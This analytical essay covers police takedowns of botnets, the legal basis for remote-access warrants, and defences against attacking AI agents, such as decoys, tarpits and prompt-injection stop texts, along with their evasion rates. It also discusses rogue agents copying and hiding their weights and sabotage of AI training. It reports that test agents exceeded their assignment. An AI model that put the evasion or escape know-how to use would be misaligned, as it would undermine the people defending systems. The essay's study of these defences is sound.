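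Snake, a spying tool of Russia's security service, the FSB, linked hundreds of computers in at least 50 countries. They passed stolen documents to one another until the documents reached Russia, so there was no central server to seize. Each copy accepted only messages that carried its own authentication code. The FBI spent years decoding this traffic, then wrote a program, PERSEUS, that impersonated the Russian operators and sent commands that made Snake overwrite vital parts of itself. Forry (2023) told the judge in *Affidavit in Support of an Application Under Rule 41 for a Warrant* that the FBI had already tested each of the eight American computers it wanted to reach. Foreign governments planned to clean computers in their own countries at the same time. The Russians had often also stolen passwords from infected machines, and deleting Snake didn't change those passwords.

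In early 2024 the department announced two operations against botnets of home and small-office routers, which Russian and Chinese state hackers were using to disguise where their traffic came from. In each case the FBI used the botnet's own functions to delete the malware from hundreds of American routers. *Recent Botnet Takedowns Allow U.S. Government to Reach Into Private Devices* (Edgar, 2024) reports that the Chinese botnet extended worldwide and that the FBI left the foreign part alone. In January 2025 the department announced that the FBI had removed PlugX, another Chinese spying tool, from about 4,200 American computers. PlugX had a built-in command to delete itself, and French police and a French security company had worked out how to send it.

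Police often combine these methods with seizures. The US Department of Justice's *Gootloader Malware Disrupted in International Cyber Operation* (2026) describes one such operation, announced on 12 November. Investigators removed the malware from more than 100 servers, including hijacked WordPress sites, and seized the American domain names that criminals used to deliver and control it. Gootloader had infected at least 25,000 computers since 2018, but most victims got it from a much smaller number of websites, so cleaning those sites was an efficient way to stop its spread.

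### What the judge approves

The American operations that reach into victims' machines rest on Rule 41 of the Federal Rules of Criminal Procedure, which governs search warrants. Before 2016 a judge could normally authorise searches only within one court district, so investigators needed a separate warrant for every district in which a botnet had victims. A new clause, Rule 41(b)(6)(B), lets a single judge issue a remote-access warrant, which allows police to reach into computers over the internet. It sets three conditions:

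- Police must be investigating a violation of section 1030(a)(5) of the federal criminal code, which covers damage to computers.
- Someone must have damaged the computers without permission.
- The computers must be in five or more districts.

These conditions are easy to meet in a botnet case. "Damage" includes any impairment of a system's integrity, so installing malware counts as damage. The eight Snake computers were in exactly five districts. A neighbouring clause covers computers whose location someone has hidden by technical means, such as anonymising software.

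Only the government presents a case to the judge. In the Qakbot application, the FBI described the botnet and the four steps it planned to take, and assured the judge that it had tested both files and examined their source code. Wilde and Landi (2024) report in *Exploring Law Enforcement Hacking as a Tool Against Transnational Cyber Crime* that an outside expert checked the method for the Exchange operation, but the rule doesn't require such a check. The judge decides whether there is probable cause, meaning reasonable grounds to link the computers to a crime. Edgar points out that it isn't the judge's job to ask how well the operation will work or what might go wrong.

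Owners usually find out afterwards. The rule requires officers to make reasonable efforts to give them a copy of the warrant, electronically if necessary. The FBI asked to delay this by up to 30 days for Qakbot and Snake, and obtained a delay of up to 60 days for the Chinese router botnet, because early notice could have alerted the hackers. For Snake, it planned to contact owners directly if it had their details and otherwise to ask their internet providers to notify them. It also promised to post public notices on two government websites, though victims were unlikely to see them there.

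### One warrant for thousands of innocent owners

The Fourth Amendment requires a warrant to describe specifically the place to be searched and the things to be seized. The Framers wanted to prevent general warrants, which had let colonial officials search largely where they liked. The Snake warrant is hard to criticise on this ground because it covered eight tested computers. The Qakbot warrant is easier to criticise because it applied to any computer in the United States that had the malware and was in contact with the botnet.

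The government argues that such a description is precise even if it covers many machines. Only an infected computer could complete an exchange with Qakbot's servers, so the method selected the right ones automatically. Edgar replies that neither the officials nor the judge knows where the devices are or who owns them. He worries more that, if deleting code counts as seizing it, a prosecutor with probable cause could next ask to delete other software that allegedly helps people commit crimes, such as file-sharing programs. The current rule would block such a request, but it has already been widened once.

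Schwarz, a former federal cybercrime prosecutor, objected in 2021 that Rule 41 exists to collect evidence, but the FBI had used it to delete evidence. He added that anyone else who sent a delete command to a stranger's server would be committing a crime under the same law the hackers had broken. Before the 2016 amendment took effect, twenty-two senators had raised concerns about using the rule to "clean" computers. The ACLU (2014), a civil liberties group, urged the rules committee to reject the whole amendment and leave the matter to Congress, but it focused on police spyware and left the botnet clause for others to examine.

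The department's defenders answer the first point by comparing malware to drugs. Iftimie, who once worked there on national security, notes that police have always been able to seize the tools of a crime as well as copy evidence. The defenders' practical argument is stronger. Forry told the judge that the FBI had too few Snake specialists to visit every computer at once, and that cleaning them one by one would have warned the Russians. Many of the remaining Exchange victims were small businesses that had failed to find the web shells despite weeks of public warnings. The lawyer April Falcon Doss, quoted by CyberScoop in *DOJ's Sandworm operation raises questions about how far feds can go* (2022), likened remote-access malware to armed bombs on private property, which agents would enter to defuse. The comparison is slightly too favorable to the operations, because a hijacked router may work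 well for its owner while it helps attack someone else, though that is also a reason not to leave the decision to the owner.

The critics seem right that a search rule is an awkward basis for repairing computers. Their examples of abuse remain hypothetical, though, and Edgar himself says the operations have apparently had no negative consequences. Courts have had few chances to test the theory because the hackers rarely stand trial and owners have little reason to sue when only malware was removed. Wilde and Landi report that some legal scholars think the operations might not survive a challenge without legislation. Edgar wants Congress to authorise the removal of malware from hijacked devices and to ban copying anything else from them. Judges could then consult independent engineers, and the government would have to report back on whether the operation worked.

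### Japan and the Netherlands

Japan passed such a law in May 2025, though with a different target. Its active cyber defence legislation lets police and the Self-Defence Forces enter a hostile server before an attack does damage and, for example, delete the attack program. The powers took effect on 1 October 2026, according to Kyodo News' *Pre-emptive cybersecurity laws enforced in Japan amid rising threats*. Police will handle most cases, including those involving hacking groups, and the military will join them in grave cases that affect national security, according to Jiji Press' *能動サイバー防御、きょう開始＝警察・自衛隊が「無害化」*. An independent commission headed by a former high-court chief gives final permission.

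Japan's government cannot use its new authority to collect and act on communications data until 23 November 2027, according to Recorded Future's *Japan Adopts Proactive Cyber Defense Strategy* (2026). Until then, it will rely heavily on information from foreign governments and on breach reports that the law now requires from infrastructure companies. This data collection is the most contested part of the system because it partly restricts the secrecy of communications guaranteed by the constitution, as Kyodo News' *Japan to enforce cyber measures to neutralize hostile servers* notes.

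The Dutch system is closer to the American one. The Computer Crime Act III, in force since 2019, made hacking an ordinary investigative power, subject to a judge's approval. It lets police break into a computer to identify its user, intercept messages or copy data. Because it also lets them make data inaccessible, a prosecutor who wants to disable malware doesn't have to argue that deleting it counts as seizing it. But police can use the power only in a criminal investigation, whereas Japan's officials can act on signs of a coming attack. That difference would matter if an AI agent were preparing to break into a power company and nobody yet knew who, if anyone, had sent it.

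### How long the effect lasts

A takedown can greatly shrink a botnet. In 2011 American officials took over the servers controlling Coreflood, a program that stole financial passwords, and sent infected computers a command to stop running it. They also gave internet companies the addresses of customers with infected computers, and the companies sent those customers warnings and clean-up tools. The number of infected machines in the United States fell from almost 800,000 to under 100,000. Edgar credits the companies' help for the fall and sees the remaining infections as evidence of the limits of a voluntary approach.

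Later gangs have been quicker to rebuild. In October 2020 Microsoft used court orders against TrickBot, a botnet that ransomware gangs relied on, while the US military reportedly ran its own operation against it. Microsoft said it had disabled 94% of TrickBot's critical servers within days. But the operators were attacking new victims early in 2021, and they did not abandon TrickBot until 2022.

Emotet, another supplier to ransomware gangs, stayed offline longer. Police in several countries seized its servers in January 2021, replaced the malware on victims' machines with a harmless file and arrested several members of the group. European participants told Wilde and Landi that they had expected Emotet to return within months. It took almost a year, which they regarded as a success.

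The FBI freed the computers that Qakbot had infected, but the people who had hijacked them remained at liberty. Qakbot reappeared within three months, according to TechRadar's *Malware affiliate pyramid scheme is shuttered by US feds*. The US Department of Justice says that its alleged leader, Rustam Gallyamov, also continued his attacks without a botnet. His group flooded companies with unwanted email, then tricked employees into granting access to their systems, and was still doing so in January 2025.

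State contractors are at least as persistent. In September 2024 the department took down a botnet of more than 200,000 devices that belonged to Integrity Technology Group, a Chinese company working for its government. In March 2026 the company was running a tool that used fraudulent email to break into networks, according to Help Net Security's *FBI disrupts Flax Typhoon hacking tools used in global cyberattacks* (2026). The FBI seized seven of its domains that autumn. An FBI supervisor told Tucker that agents would keep watching for attempts to rebuild (*The FBI has seized tools used by Chinese hackers for cyber operations*, 2026).

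These cases are hard to compare because different things were measured in each. A count of infected machines, for example, is a poor guide to how many attacks still happen. The best evidence on attacks comes from seizures of DDoS-for-hire sites, whose customers pay to flood a website with traffic until it fails. A team led by the Cambridge researcher Anh Vu studied two waves of seizures, in December 2022 and May 2023. More than half of the sites in the first wave came back, typically within a day, though the new versions attracted far fewer visitors. The first wave cut attacks worldwide by 20 to 40% for at most about six weeks, and the second had little effect.

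Based on this record, a government should expect a takedown to disrupt an operation for between a few weeks and a year. That delay can still be very valuable, because some people avoid a ransomware attack entirely and repeated takedowns force a gang to keep paying for new servers. The delay would be less reassuring if an AI system used it to make more copies of itself.

### Operations against schemes that used AI

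Police and companies have disrupted at least two schemes that depended on generative AI. In July 2024 the US Justice Department acted against a network of fake accounts on the social media site X. Russia's state broadcaster RT had developed the network, and an FSB officer's organisation used it. The network's software generated fictitious people with AI, many of them supposedly American, whose accounts posted Russian propaganda. The department's *Justice Department Leads Efforts Among Federal, International, and Private Sector Partners* reports that the FBI seized two domain names and obtained a warrant to search 968 accounts.

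The software needed an email address to register each fake person, and the operators ran their email through these two domains. X voluntarily suspended the remaining accounts. The department said that the FSB's use of American domain names violated the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, so it didn't need to show that the propaganda itself was illegal. But these steps didn't disable the software, and its owners could buy another domain for a few dollars.

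On 12 June 2026 Google sued a group it called "Outsider Enterprise", in its first lawsuit alongside the FBI and American phone companies. Google said the group, based in China, used the company's Gemini model to defraud people by impersonating the postal service, a toll system and Google itself. The Decoder's *Google files first joint lawsuit with FBI over Chinese AI scam network* (2026) reports that the group built 131 software kits for setting up fake sites. Over two weeks in May the group sent 2.5 million messages to Android users.

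In its lawsuit against Outsider Enterprise, Google asked for a restraining order that would let companies and police work together to seize domains and freeze accounts. Google says a similar order in November 2025 shut down a scam service called Lighthouse within hours, according to The Next Web's *Google sues suspected Chinese cybercrime ring that used Gemini* (2026). *Google Sues China-Based Outsider Enterprise Over Gemini‑Aided Phishing*, from the news aggregator Particle.news, reports that the FBI also seized Outsider's domains, an online shop and payment wallets.

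In both cases the authorities targeted the ordinary parts of the business. A scammer can use AI to write a thousand websites, but each still needs an address, and somebody has to collect the money. This approach should keep working against AI-run fraud, but it is less useful against an agent that breaks into computers directly and needs no customers or public website.

### What carries over to AI agents

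A bot in an ordinary botnet acts on commands from its operator. If police cut it off, it may stay infected for years but do very little, which is why the FBI could leave other malware on Qakbot victims' machines and still call the operation a success. An AI agent that already has a goal can choose its next step without an operator's commands. If it relies on a hosted model, cutting that connection would leave it able to do little more than a disconnected bot, but if the model's weights are on the same machine, it can keep operating.

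#### How many machines can hold the model

A model's size limits where it can run. Its weights are numbers called parameters. Multiplying the number of parameters by the bits used to store each one, then dividing by eight, gives the size of the weights in bytes. A model with 70 billion parameters at 16 bits each therefore needs 140 gigabytes (GB) of memory for its weights, plus some for the text it is working on. A model with 7 billion parameters at 4 bits each needs 3.5 GB for its weights.

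| Parameters | Bits per parameter | Size of weights | Time to copy at 100 megabits per second | Typical machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 billion | 16 | 140 GB | About 3 hours | A server with data-centre chips |
| 70 billion | 4 | 35 GB | About 47 minutes | A powerful workstation |
| 7 billion | 4 | 3.5 GB | About 5 minutes | An ordinary laptop |

Relatively few machines can run the largest version quickly. Most are in data centres, whose owners know who is paying and can respond to a warrant. Police looking for a rogue copy could start with a list of hosting companies, much as they do when looking for a botnet's command server. Many leading open-weight models are several times larger, so fewer companies could host them.

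Storing each parameter in fewer bits, as in the middle row of the table, weakens this advantage. It makes a model somewhat less accurate but can let a well-equipped hobbyist run it. Storage is also much cheaper than computing power. An inexpensive disk can hold all 140 GB, so spare copies may remain elsewhere after a government seizes the server running the model.

A 7-billion-parameter model could hide on hundreds of millions of computers, and finding every copy would be hopeless. But it would be much worse at breaking into networks than the models attackers now prefer, most of which are large and many of which are hosted by companies. So for now, the most dangerous agents tend to depend on machines that police can find, though this will become less true as small models improve.

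#### When there is no command server

Criminals have tried for years to build botnets that police can't disable by seizing one part. Glassworm, which infected software developers' computers, could look up its operators' current servers in three public places: transactions on the Solana blockchain, the file-sharing network BitTorrent and event titles in Google Calendar. If defenders had blocked one, the operators could have used the others to send infected machines to new servers. CrowdStrike's *Disrupting Glassworm* (2026) reports that the security company, with Google and the non-profit Shadowserver Foundation, cut off all three and the direct connections to the servers simultaneously on 26 May.

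The Sality botnet had operated since 2003, and for much of that time its infected computers passed instructions directly to one another. Each kept a list of other infected machines and checked every 40 minutes whether they were still online. Seizing any one of them achieved nothing, as Europol pointed out in TechCentral.ie's *International effort shuts down long-running Sality botnet*.

On 31 August 2026, CrowdStrike and partners including the FBI attacked the peer lists kept by Sality's bots. Their computers joined the network by posing as infected machines, which was easy because Sality did not verify the identity of its peers. They then made the bots replace their real peers with CrowdStrike's machines. Bots behind firewalls were harder to reach, so the defenders waited for them to make contact before emptying their lists. CrowdStrike's *Peer Pressure* (2026) puts the number of infected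 machines at more than 15,000. The malware is still on them, but its operator can no longer send it anything new. Police in four countries also took action against Sality's domains, according to the US Department of Justice's *Sality Malware Disrupted in International Cyber Takedown*.

CrowdStrike's conclusion that no botnet is invincible is fair for botnets, but Sality had an unusual weakness. Its operator could not change how the bots communicated without splitting the network, so the communication rules had stayed the same for two decades and defenders had plenty of time to study them. AI agents can write a new communication system whenever the old one fails. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents had a new message board within about a day of the company restarting its tests. An operation against such agents could easily come too late if it takes months to prepare.

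Agents that work together still have to find one another and decide which messages to trust. Investigators who obtained their passwords could communicate with them, as the FBI did with Snake, and perhaps persuade them to stop. An agent that works alone doesn't check in with others, so police can't count its copies by waiting for them to make contact, as CrowdStrike now does with Sality, or send them a command to stop. Police would have to find each machine and get into it some other way, possibly by exploiting a flaw in its software, with a greater risk of damaging the machine.

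#### Where the warrant would fall short

Rule 41(b)(6)(B) would suit an agent that had spread across hijacked American computers, because the break-ins would count as damage. If the agent were running on a server its operator had rented legitimately, police would need another route, because nobody would have damaged that server. If the server is in the United States, they can serve an ordinary warrant on the hosting company. If they can't tell where it is, they could try Rule 41's clause on hidden locations.

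The offence the FBI relied on in the Snake case requires someone who knowingly sends a program or command and intentionally causes damage. If a rogue AI agent escaped from a test and broke into computers that nobody meant it to touch, there might be no such person. The FBI could probably still get its warrant in the first days, because the rule requires only an investigation of the crime and investigators would not yet know whether a human was responsible. Once they established that the break-in was an accident, the legal basis would be weaker, even if the agent was still spreading. Congress could fix this by authorising the clean-up of hijacked computers whether or not anyone had committed a crime.

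Investigators can study ARTEX's code before they need to act, and they can start from the control panel addresses that scans have found. But a single warrant of the kind used against botnets would not cover panels that separate users run on their own machines, some for legitimate testing. Police would have to show a judge which panels were being used for crime and then approach the hosting companies in batches, while the attackers moved to new servers.

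## Decoys and planted text that stop attacking AI agents

Police have to find a machine before they can seize or clean it. But a defender can influence an attacking AI agent without knowing where it runs, which model it uses or who is behind it, because the agent chooses each command based on the target's last reply, and the defender controls that reply.

Planted material can waste an agent's time and its operator's money, stop the agent, or make it expose or damage the machine it runs on. Some of this material is ordinary deception, such as a fake password file that looks worth stealing. Other material uses prompt injection, which is text that a language model follows instead of its user's instructions. *The Promptware Kill Chain* (Brodt, Feldman and colleagues, 2026) explains that this is possible because a model receives its user's instructions and the server's reply as one stream of text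 and can't reliably tell instructions from data. Criminals use prompt injection to hijack other people's AI assistants, and defenders can use it against criminals' agents. Unlike data poisoning, which alters what a model learns in training, prompt injection affects only the agents that read it.

### A file system with no end

*Hacking Back the AI-Hacker* (Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and Ateniese, 2024) presented one of the first tools for this, a free program called Mantis. Mantis adds decoys to a real server, such as a login page with a well-known security flaw. When an agent breaks into a decoy, Mantis plants text in its reply that is hidden from human visitors. Waiting for the break-in helps confirm that the visitor is hostile. The researchers also found that agents were easier to steer once they had made some progress.

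In Mantis's passive mode, the planted text leads the agent into a "tarpit", an endless fake file system. Each folder the agent opens contains new ones with names that suggest secrets, and in the tests no agent turned back. Mantis can also list thousands of folders at once, which raises the attacker's bill because AI companies charge for every word a model reads. In active mode, the text gets the agent to open a connection that gives the defender control of the agent's machine.

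The team tested three attack agents, running on GPT-4o or Claude 3.5 Sonnet, against three very easy practice machines, with ten attempts per combination. Without Mantis, the agents broke in on six to ten of the ten attempts. With it, they succeeded less than 3% of the time, and Mantis trapped the agent or took over its machine in about 95% of runs. The easy targets made the test harder for Mantis, because an agent could find the real weakness in a few steps. Some did so after they failed to break the fake login page and moved on to the real service.

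### Exploiting an agent's habits

*Cloak, Honey, Trap* (Ayzenshteyn, Weiss and Mirsky, USENIX Security 2025) widened the range of tricks. Cloaks hide or misdescribe valuable systems, honey reveals that an intruder is an AI, and traps stall it or make it give up. Only one of the paper's 15 techniques requires prompt injection. Most of the others exploit agents' habits. For example, the attack agent PentestGPT tends to follow one lead to its end before trying another, and in 20 trials it consistently followed a chain of 250 nested folders to the bottom. In another test, the researchers lured it into listing more than 2,000 files. Because the agent kept the list in its memory, every later step took about 60 times as long.

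The team planted false or disruptive material in 4,233 samples of files, web pages and server messages, then showed them to three attack agents running on four models. The techniques worked 55% to 68% of the time on average, depending on the model. In full attacks on 11 practice machines, PentestGPT running on GPT-4o never broke into a machine that held ten planted items. This result slightly overstates the effect of the defence, because the agent also failed to break into four of the 11 machines when they were undefended.

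An attacker who knows about the traps can warn the agent about them. One set of warnings cut the traps' success rate from 84% to about 1%, but the agent then also rejected 94% of genuine material, which made it useless for hacking. A combination of several detectors did better, cutting the rate to 14% while rejecting 25% of genuine material. Ayzenshteyn and colleagues point out that an agent that meets ten traps would still probably fall for at least one. They assumed that no human would rescue a stuck agent, but people do supervise ARTEX attacks, so an operator could notice the problem and restart the run.

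### Moving the attacker to a copy

The best recent evidence comes from a defence that lets the attack continue somewhere harmless. Roh, Ryu and colleagues (2026), in *A Gingerbread House for LLM Agents*, had Claude Opus 4.8 study each web application's code in advance and plan fake pages and credentials for it. During an attack, a separate program watches each visitor's requests. If a visitor uses a fake credential, for instance, the program sends all of that visitor's new requests to an isolated copy of the application, so any break-in that follows affects only the copy.

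The tests used 40 tasks based on real, critical flaws in web software. Opus 4.8, acting as the attacker, compromised 26 of the real applications without the defence and five with it. ARTEX, running on one of the DeepSeek Flash models that real attackers favour, compromised 20 without the defence and none with it, although only 31 of its 40 defended runs were valid. On 20 new tasks, its total fell from 15 to none. ARTEX also reported a planted secret as genuine on a quarter of the defended tasks, which would have misled a criminal operator. The planning typically cost a little over $2 per application and took 7 to 16 minutes.

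This is a strong result against a current model and a tool that criminals use, but the defence has gaps. The program treats an attacker who changes identity as a new visitor, and requests sent before it recognises an attack still reach the real application.

Decoys that leave the real system reachable have a mixed record. Roh and colleagues report that one such defence, AgentSnare, prevented every real break-in on 15 tasks, while another, AgentTrap, only reduced attackers' success from 95.8% to 79.2%. *Optional Traps* (Ghifiardi, 2026) describes a small model that ignored every decoy because it had already found a real key the server was leaking.

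Ghifiardi then measured what decoys add to ordinary repairs. A smaller model stole the records in all 20 sessions when the leak was open and in none after he closed it. Putting a fake key where the leak had been could not reduce thefts further, but it let the system detect the attacker and cut it off in 19 of 20 sessions. The models were far weaker than those criminals use, so the exact figures may not carry over, but it probably still makes sense to repair the weakness first and then add a decoy as an alarm.

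A larger survey, which the security company Horizon3.ai describes in *Hacking the Hackers* (2026), also suggests that decoys work best as alarms. Horizon3.ai showed 21 models the kind of information an intruder collects and asked what they would attack. The models chose the bait 78.5% of the time, compared with 37% for human security testers. They usually chose it even when their written reasoning identified it as a trap. But the bait did not draw them away from real weaknesses, which they also chose to attack. The models were answering a questionnaire, and an agent may behave differently in a live break-in, where a mistake can end its access.

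### Telling an agent to stop

A decoy usually protects one system from intruders, but planted text could in principle stop any harmful agent that reads it, including one that nobody controls. Lee, Kim and Park (2025) tested this in *Can We Stop Malicious AI?*, since updated with newer models. They gave web-browsing agents 550 harmful requests, such as collecting people's personal details or scanning a site for flaws. The second page each agent opened contained one of four kinds of text. The researchers counted how often the agent stopped as soon as it read the text, excluding runs in which it had already refused. They also gave harmless tasks to an agent running on GPT-5.2.

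| Planted text | Harmful runs stopped, average across models | Harmless tasks completed, GPT-5.2 only |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 78.7% |
| AutoGuard, a text chosen by automated trial and error | 47.1% | 22.0% |
| Direct order to stop | 46.3% | 0.8% |
| Legal warning | 22.6% | 1.6% |
| Computer-generated string of characters | 3.7% | 48.4% |

AutoGuard tries to convince the model that its task is illegitimate. At best, it stopped 98% of runs, with an agent that used Grok-4.3 and could also process images. The lowest average across the four texts was 9%, on Gemma 4. These rates are upper limits because real agents may never open the page that contains the text.

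Attackers can also tell their agents in advance to ignore such text, which cut AutoGuard's success rate to 16% and the direct order's to 8%. On a model with its safety training removed, AutoGuard and the direct order each still stopped more than a third of runs, but the legal warning stopped almost none. A warning might not have stopped OpenAI's agents in July 2026 either, since some had already noted that Hugging Face was outside their assignment and carried on.

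The bigger problem for a government, shown in the last column of the table, is that text that stops a thief's agent also stops a customer's shopping assistant. Lee and colleagues suggest placing it only where harm is concentrated, such as payment pages or tools for exporting data in bulk, but honest agents use those too. Mantis is more selective because it responds only to a break-in. Even that kind of trigger can catch a legitimate agent. In one of Ghifiardi's trials, an agent that already had the correct key found the fake one, used it and lost its access. His system blocks a visitor for only 15 minutes, which is sensible when the visitor may be innocent.

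### How long the weakness will last

Developers are training models to resist prompt injection, so the results for GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet are weak evidence of how today's attackers would respond. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) is a newer test of how often ordinary agents obey planted instructions. With no added protection, the older GPT-4o mini obeyed a standard text in 43% to 88% of cases, depending on the type of task, while Claude Haiku 4.5 obeyed it in 0.3% of cases.

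Rewriting the text can restore some of its effectiveness. Ma and colleagues had another model revise the text up to six times, based only on whether earlier versions had worked. Against one filter protecting GPT-4o mini, this raised the success rate from zero to 28%. It worked best when users had let the content the agent read determine what it should do. Attack agents often have similarly open-ended instructions, so they may be easier to redirect than an assistant told to pay one bill, but Ma and colleagues didn't test them.

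A defender could tailor the text in this way if it knew which model was attacking. Pasquini, Reworr and colleagues (2026), in *Say Shibboleth*, built fake services that make a visitor write something, such as the reason for a change, before releasing the bait. They identified the correct model out of 15 about 90% of the time, using the agent's answers and choice of words. The method doesn't depend on prompt injection, and the writing still gave useful clues when agents were told to hide their identity.

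Decoys should keep working after prompt injection stops, because even a model that obeys only its user has to try a password to learn whether it is real. But decoys will become less effective. In *Rouxii* (2026), attack agents that had been told about decoys recognised them 97% of the time, compared with 19% for agents that had not.

A government that relies on prompt injection also has a reason to keep models vulnerable. Its cyber agency might discover wording that reliably stops a popular model, then hesitate to tell the developer. Criminals could use the same weakness against agents in banks, hospitals and government. Brodt and colleagues reviewed 36 studies and incidents and found many attacks in which planted text led to data theft or spread to other systems, rather than just causing a single bad answer.

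Leaving AI models open to prompt injection so that defenders can use it against malicious agents seems like a mistake. Attackers can switch models or filter what their agents read, while millions of honest users would stay exposed. A government would do better to help developers fix the weakness and to rely mainly on decoys for its own defence. Even after a fix, defenders could still use planted text against some agents, because older open-weight models that people have already downloaded would remain vulnerable.

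### Where defence becomes hacking back

Two of the traps in *Cloak, Honey, Trap* use planted material to persuade an agent to run a program, but they differ in whose machine runs it. In the first, the program is on the defender's server and sets off an alarm. In the second, the agent downloads the program and runs it on the machine it is attacking from, which could give the defender control of that machine. All three attack agents the researchers tested could be led to do this. *Say Shibboleth* treats methods like the second as a form of hacking back and therefore unsuitable for general use.

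The main American computer crime law has no exception for victims who strike back, though it does exempt lawfully authorised work by police and intelligence agencies. A company might argue that the agent chose to run the program, but this is a weak argument because the company wrote the text to make the agent run it, and the machine's owner never agreed to that. Companies should not use this method unless Congress licenses private hacking, as some people propose. The FBI could perhaps use it with a remote-access warrant.

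Tarpits are easier to justify because the defender only answers requests that reach its own server. The justification is weaker for a tarpit built to run up a large bill, because the attacker may be using a stolen key and the bill could go to another victim.

The attack on Hugging Face shows how easily a counterstrike could hit the wrong party. If Hugging Face had used Mantis in its active mode, it might unknowingly have taken control of a machine belonging to OpenAI or to another party whose systems the agents had passed through.

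### What a government could do with these methods

The simplest step is for a government to put decoys on its own networks. It needs no warrant to place a fake password on a server it owns. The main expenses would probably be maintaining isolated copies of important applications and paying staff to respond to alarms.

A government could also pay for open tools that small organisations can use. Mantis, the *Cloak, Honey, Trap* software and the *Say Shibboleth* traps are already public. Attackers can study public code too, so the money would be best spent on tools that generate different decoys for each network.

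A government could require critical infrastructure operators to follow advice like the NCSC's on false credentials and tripwires. The rule should require basic repairs first, given Ghifiardi's results, and then tests of whether operators notice when someone touches a decoy. It shouldn't prescribe one standard decoy, because attackers would soon teach their agents to recognise it. Automatic blocking also needs limits in places such as hospitals and power companies, where cutting off a legitimate agent could interrupt a vital service.

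Sharing the alarms would also help networks that have not adopted these steps. If traps on several networks identify the same hosted model, officials can ask the company that runs it to look for the attacker's account and close it.

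## Sabotaging the training or the hardware of an AI project

Decoys work against an AI agent that is already attacking someone, but a government that fears a rival state's AI project may want to act earlier, while the model is still in training. Companies in the rival state won't take its orders, so it would have to sabotage the training or damage the hardware, preferably in secret. States have sabotaged each other's nuclear and scientific work before. The best-studied case is Stuxnet, malware that reached Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz around 2009. Most experts attribute it to the United States and Israel, though neither has officially admitted it.

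### What Stuxnet did to Iran's centrifuges

Natanz enriched uranium in thousands of centrifuges, fast-spinning tubes that separate out the kind of uranium needed for fuel or bombs. The plant's control computers had no internet connection. Albright, Brannan and Walrond (2010), in *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1,000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant?*, suggest that staff unknowingly carried Stuxnet in on a removable drive.

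Stuxnet acted only if it found enough motor-control devices of two particular makes. It then switched off the warnings to the plant's operators and changed the speed of the motors. Iran's centrifuges were designed to turn about 1,064 times a second, and their rotors break somewhere above 1,400. Stuxnet raised the speed towards 1,410 for 15 minutes and then restored it. About 27 days later it slowed the motors for 50 minutes, and after another 27 days the cycle began again. The long pauses suggest that the attackers wanted the plant to seem unreliable. Langner's *To kill a centrifuge* describes an earlier and much more complex part of the code, meant to damage the rotors by raising the gas pressure.

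In late 2009 or early 2010, Iran replaced about 1,000 centrifuges, more than a tenth of the 8,692 it had installed at the peak. The evidence that Stuxnet caused the losses is circumstantial. Perhaps 10% of these centrifuges broke each year anyway, and a badly made batch could explain some of the losses. Albright and colleagues also couldn't confirm that Natanz used the devices Stuxnet looked for. But the centrifuge speeds in Stuxnet's code very closely match those of the Iranian model, and Iran's president admitted that hostile software had caused problems in a "limited number" of centrifuges.

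How long Stuxnet delayed Iran's nuclear program is disputed. American officials claimed a delay of 18 months to two years, according to *Stuxnet*, an article in Inquiries Journal. But Iran's production of low-enriched uranium rose while the centrifuges were failing. In a follow-up quoted by Iran Times, Albright's institute concluded that Stuxnet had slowed the plant's expansion in 2010 but had not delayed the build-up of uranium. The Cato Institute notes that the stockpile grew from 839 kilograms in 2008 to 8,271 in 2013.

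In *Are Cyber-Weapons Effective?*, Ivanka Barzashka of King's College London rejects the idea that Stuxnet stalled Iran's nuclear programme. She even thinks it helped Iran, because it made the Iranians guard their plants better while the rest of the world relaxed, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Did Stuxnet help rather than hinder Iran’s nuclear program?*

The size of Iran's enriched uranium stockpile doesn't show how much Stuxnet delayed enrichment, since nobody knows how fast the stockpile would have grown without the attack. Production stayed far below what the centrifuges were designed to achieve. Iran may also have had materials for only 12,000 to 15,000 centrifuges, which would make the loss of 1,000 more serious than it seems. Still, a two-year delay is hard to reconcile with the record. Stuxnet probably slowed the plant's growth for some months, a modest effect for one of the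 most sophisticated pieces of malware ever found.

Stuxnet also spread beyond its target. By September 2010 the security company Symantec had counted about 100,000 infected computers, roughly 40% of them outside Iran. Most came to little harm because Stuxnet checked for specific equipment before attacking. A similar check would be harder to write for an AI data centre, because companies around the world train models on the same Nvidia chips with much of the same free software.

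Later sabotage at Natanz also left outsiders knowing less about the programme they were trying to slow. In April 2021 an explosion, widely attributed to Israel, cut the plant's power and damaged thousands of centrifuges. Iran then restricted international inspectors' access.

#### Fast16 and wrong answers

Stuxnet broke machines, but a saboteur could instead make them calculate wrongly. In April 2026, the security company SentinelOne uncovered an example called Fast16, which dates from 2005. According to Paganini's *Fast16* (2026), it spread through networks and altered the results of software for high-precision calculations. It could cause anything from faulty research results to the failure of physical equipment. Schneier on Security's *Fast16 Malware* (2026) describes it as almost certainly the work of a state, probably the United States, and says it was used against Iran.

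Training an AI model is a very long calculation, and nobody knows the right answer in advance. If sabotage makes a model worse than its developers hoped, they may blame bad luck or a bug. They have some protection because they test the model repeatedly during training and save copies along the way. If they notice the problem and have a clean earlier copy, they lose only the work done since that copy was saved.

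### Deterrence by threat of sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy*, a March 2025 paper by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, proposes building an international order around such attacks. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang ran the data company Scale AI at the time. They argue that the first state to build superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than people at nearly all mental tasks, might dominate every other state or lose control of the AI. Either outcome would threaten its rivals' survival, so they would sabotage the project before it was finished. If every state expects this, none should try to race ahead.

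They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction, and they think it already describes the position of the leading AI powers. A state could escalate through five steps:

1. Espionage against a project's staff, their devices and their workplace messages.
2. Covert sabotage, in which insiders or hackers degrade the training, steal the weights or make chips fail more often.
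3. Open cyberattacks on data centres or the power plants that supply them.
4. Physical attacks on the same buildings, which Hendrycks and colleagues think are probably unnecessary.
5. Wider hostilities, such as attacks on many data centres or threats against targets unrelated to AI.

The threat works only if a state can see what its rival is doing. Spies and agreed inspections could together provide this information. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that AI systems might eventually carry out the inspections and report only whether a site is creating dangerous new models, so that no human inspector learns any secrets.

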